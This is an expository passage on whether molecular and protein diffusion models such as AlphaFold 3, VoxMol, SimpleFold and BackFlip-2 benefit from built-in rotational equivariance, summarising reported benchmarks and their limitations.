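AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of complexes that can include proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain that they abandoned AlphaFold 2's frames because removing most of its structure module's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy, and because frames are awkward for general molecules.

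Its replacement is a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into structures. In training, the model takes the true atomic coordinates, randomly rotates and shifts them, adds noise, and learns to predict the coordinates without the noise. In the initial stage of training, each structure yields 48 noisy examples per step. Only the diffusion module works on atomic coordinates in a particular pose, so the trunk doesn't have to be rerun for each rotated copy. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the trunk's features.

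Abramson and colleagues report that the architecture required no invariance or equivariance under rotation or translation of the whole molecule. This goes further than most unconstrained potentials, which still build in translation symmetry. Leaving it out is safer in a generator, which always starts from noise centred on the same point and so is never given a molecule far outside the range of positions it was trained on.

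AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained for protein complexes, on single proteins, protein complexes and antibodies. A model can therefore reach this accuracy without the symmetry constraint. The comparison does not show whether dropping the constraint helped, because the trunk, training data and training method also changed, and it did not include a constrained diffusion module trained on the same data with the same computation.

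Abramson and colleagues also trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which does have frames. They did this because diffusion models tend to generate plausible structure in regions of a protein that have none, and the added predictions greatly reduced the problem.

The model sometimes predicts molecules with the wrong handedness (chirality). On PoseBusters, a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of its predictions had this error, even though the model received reference structures with the correct handedness and the ranking of its predictions penalised such errors. For one bacterial enzyme, it predicted the alpha form of a sugar acid instead of the beta form. The two forms differ in the arrangement around one carbon atom.

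Building in rotational symmetry wouldn't by itself prevent errors in handedness, because no rotation turns a molecule into its mirror image. Adding reflection symmetry could make them worse, since the generator would then have to make both mirror images equally likely if its inputs carried no information about handedness. AlphaFold 2 learned handedness mainly from its frame-based loss, which AlphaFold 3 no longer uses.

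### Symmetry of a distribution

A potential must satisfy f(gx) = g f(x) for every structure it receives. A generator produces random samples, so the corresponding requirement is that a molecule is equally likely to appear in every pose:

p(gx) = p(x).

Nowara and colleagues prove that a model with an equivariant denoiser is equally likely to generate a molecule in any orientation. The starting noise is equally likely to be y or its rotated version Ry. If the denoiser D satisfies D(Ry) = R D(y), then whenever y leads to the molecule x, Ry leads to Rx, so x and Rx are equally likely.

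The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because randomly rotating each finished sample makes any generator's distribution exactly symmetric under rotation. This takes no extra runs of the network and can't make a sample worse, since a molecule's orientation doesn't affect whether it is stable. The same step wouldn't fix a potential, because the energy it predicts for a given molecule would then vary randomly from one call to the next.

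Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023), in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, make a similar distinction between two uses of generative models. A model that assigns a probability to a given molecular shape should assign the same probability whatever the molecule's position and orientation. This consistency matters less for a model that only generates shapes, because the properties of interest depend on the atoms' positions relative to one another.

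chaitjo extends the argument to the denoiser. If it gives different answers for two rotated versions of the same noisy input, no harm is done as long as both answers are plausible molecules. The noisy intermediate structures aren't physical anyway, so the extra training steps that a fast transformer allows may matter more than exact symmetry. After Bekkers's reply about scaling, however, chaitjo concluded that the best choice of denoiser may depend heavily on the problem.

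Symmetry matters again when the generator's input already has a position and orientation. For example, a chemist may want variants of a promising molecule, and these shouldn't depend on how the original was oriented.

### Shapes of small molecules

Most drug-like molecules can twist about some of their bonds, so one molecule has many stable shapes, called *conformers*. Earlier conformer generators used equivariant networks or generated only the twist angles. The second method relies on rules to find the bonds that can twist, and these rules may fail for complex molecules.

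Wang and colleagues' model, Molecular Conformer Fields, uses neither kind of built-in knowledge. It labels each atom using the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the molecule's bonds, and a general-purpose transformer learns to remove noise from the atoms' raw coordinates. The model outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, by a margin that grew with model size.

They conclude that generalisation here doesn't require rotational equivariance, which follows because the model generalised without it. The growing margin is weaker evidence about the constraint, since the competing methods differed in much more than symmetry. The bond network, like a protein sequence, has no orientation, so the task doesn't test whether the model handles rotated inputs correctly.

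### Generating from a rotated molecule

Nowara and colleagues tested the harder case, in which generation starts from an existing molecule. They used about 1.1 million drug-like molecules, each stored as a three-dimensional grid of atomic densities. VoxMol, an ordinary convolutional network with 111 million parameters, was trained on randomly rotated molecules. The constrained version, E3NN, had only 0.5 million parameters because larger ones took too long to train. Even at that size, one pass through its training data took 90 minutes, compared with two hours for VoxMol.

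Nowara and colleagues generated 5,000 molecules from 100 seed molecules in one orientation and 5,000 more from the same seeds turned by multiples of 90 degrees. In each run, they added noise to a seed, took 100 random steps through noisy versions and removed the noise at every tenth step. The table shows the percentage of molecules that were chemically stable and the percentage that were unique, with the result for unrotated seeds first in each pair.

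| Network | Parameters | Stable | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3NN, constrained | 0.5 million | 41 / 41 | 95 / 95 |
| VoxMol | 111 million | 72 / 71 | 57 / 57 |
| VoxMol without rotated copies | 111 million | 66 / 61 | 75 / 83 |
| VoxMol, medium | 28 million | 67 / 64 | 77 / 81 |
| VoxMol, small | 7 million | 53 / 49 | 90 / 92 |
| VoxMol, half the training data | 111 million | 75 / 70 | 46 / 53 |

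Only the constrained network and the full VoxMol gave nearly the same results for both sets of seeds. The other models' results differed by a few percentage points, much less than the variation within each experiment (15 to 30 points for stability), but stability always fell and uniqueness always rose. The distributions of chemical properties also shifted. For the number of heavy atoms, the difference between the distributions (zero if identical) was 0.0023 for E3NN and 0.0035 for the full VoxMol, but 0.031 for the medium VoxMol and 0.073 for the one trained on half the data.

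Denoising alone became almost equivariant with far less data. Small errors may accumulate over the many steps of generation, but Nowara and colleagues instead suspect that the denoising loss levels off before the network has learned everything needed for generation.

VoxMol generated stable molecules far more often than E3NN, but its outputs were much more repetitive. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of symmetry at equal model size, but it reflects a practical limit, because the unconstrained VoxMol could be 200 times larger for roughly similar time per pass. VoxMol's internal features also changed markedly when the same molecule was rotated, which suggests that it stores the same knowledge separately for different orientations. Nowara and colleagues think this may explain why it needs so many parameters.

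In a separate test, the networks predicted how far a molecule's shape departs from a sphere. With denoising as an additional training task, the VoxMol trained without rotated copies had a lower error than the one trained with them (0.035 against 0.046). But its predictions for rotated versions of the same molecule differed by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.019 for the other model, so choosing by error alone would have favoured the model that depends more on orientation.

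### Folding models since AlphaFold 3

*SimpleFold* (2025) removes more of AlphaFold's architecture, using only general-purpose transformer blocks, without frames or the features for pairs of residues that both AlphaFold versions rely on. It learns to turn random noise into a protein structure and must learn the symmetries from data. The paper reports that accuracy improved with scale and that the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive on standard tests.

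According to the Blopig blog post *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, SimpleFold is a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. SimpleFold drops AlphaFold 2's pair features as well as its built-in symmetry, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed to the loss of symmetry alone.

*Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, and its results favour the equivariance constraint. It introduces BackFlip-2, which predicts how much each residue of a protein moves and in which directions. The output for each residue is a 3 × 3 covariance matrix C, which becomes RCRᵀ when the protein rotates by R. The study trained versions with and without an equivariant output, representing the matrix the same way in both. The table gives medians over the test proteins.

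| Measure | Equivariant | Not equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between predicted and true covariances (lower is better) | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Correlation of how residues move together (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the amount each residue moves (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Error in the amount each residue moves (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Equivariance helps most on the measures that depend on direction. The two versions are almost equal on the amount of motion, which can be calculated from the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, a quantity that rotation doesn't change. When the matrix was written differently, the non-equivariant version had the lower error for the amount of motion, 0.33 against 0.35, but it was still worse on the covariances. Unlike AlphaFold, BackFlip-2 starts from a structure that already has a pose, so its output has to rotate with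 its input.

AlphaFold 3 also prompted a direct test, in *Improving Molecular Modeling with Geometric GNNs* (2024), of whether a deeper unconstrained network could learn the symmetry and match one that used standard poses. The networks predicted the energy of a molecule on a catalyst surface after its atoms settle. Even with up to 26 layers, the unconstrained networks did not match the version with standard poses on error or equivariance. The study tested only one design, FAENet, and notes that larger datasets might change the result.

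Molecule generation can also benefit from a built-in symmetry. As described earlier, the rotation-equivariant version of Vadgama and colleagues' design generated stable molecules more often than the version without that symmetry. Their dataset, QM9, is far smaller than the one used to train VoxMol. The result fits Lippmann and Hamprecht's argument that a built-in symmetry can be decisive when data are expensive to obtain. However, neither Vadgama and colleagues nor Nowara and colleagues compared equally large generators with and without the symmetry on increasing amounts of data.
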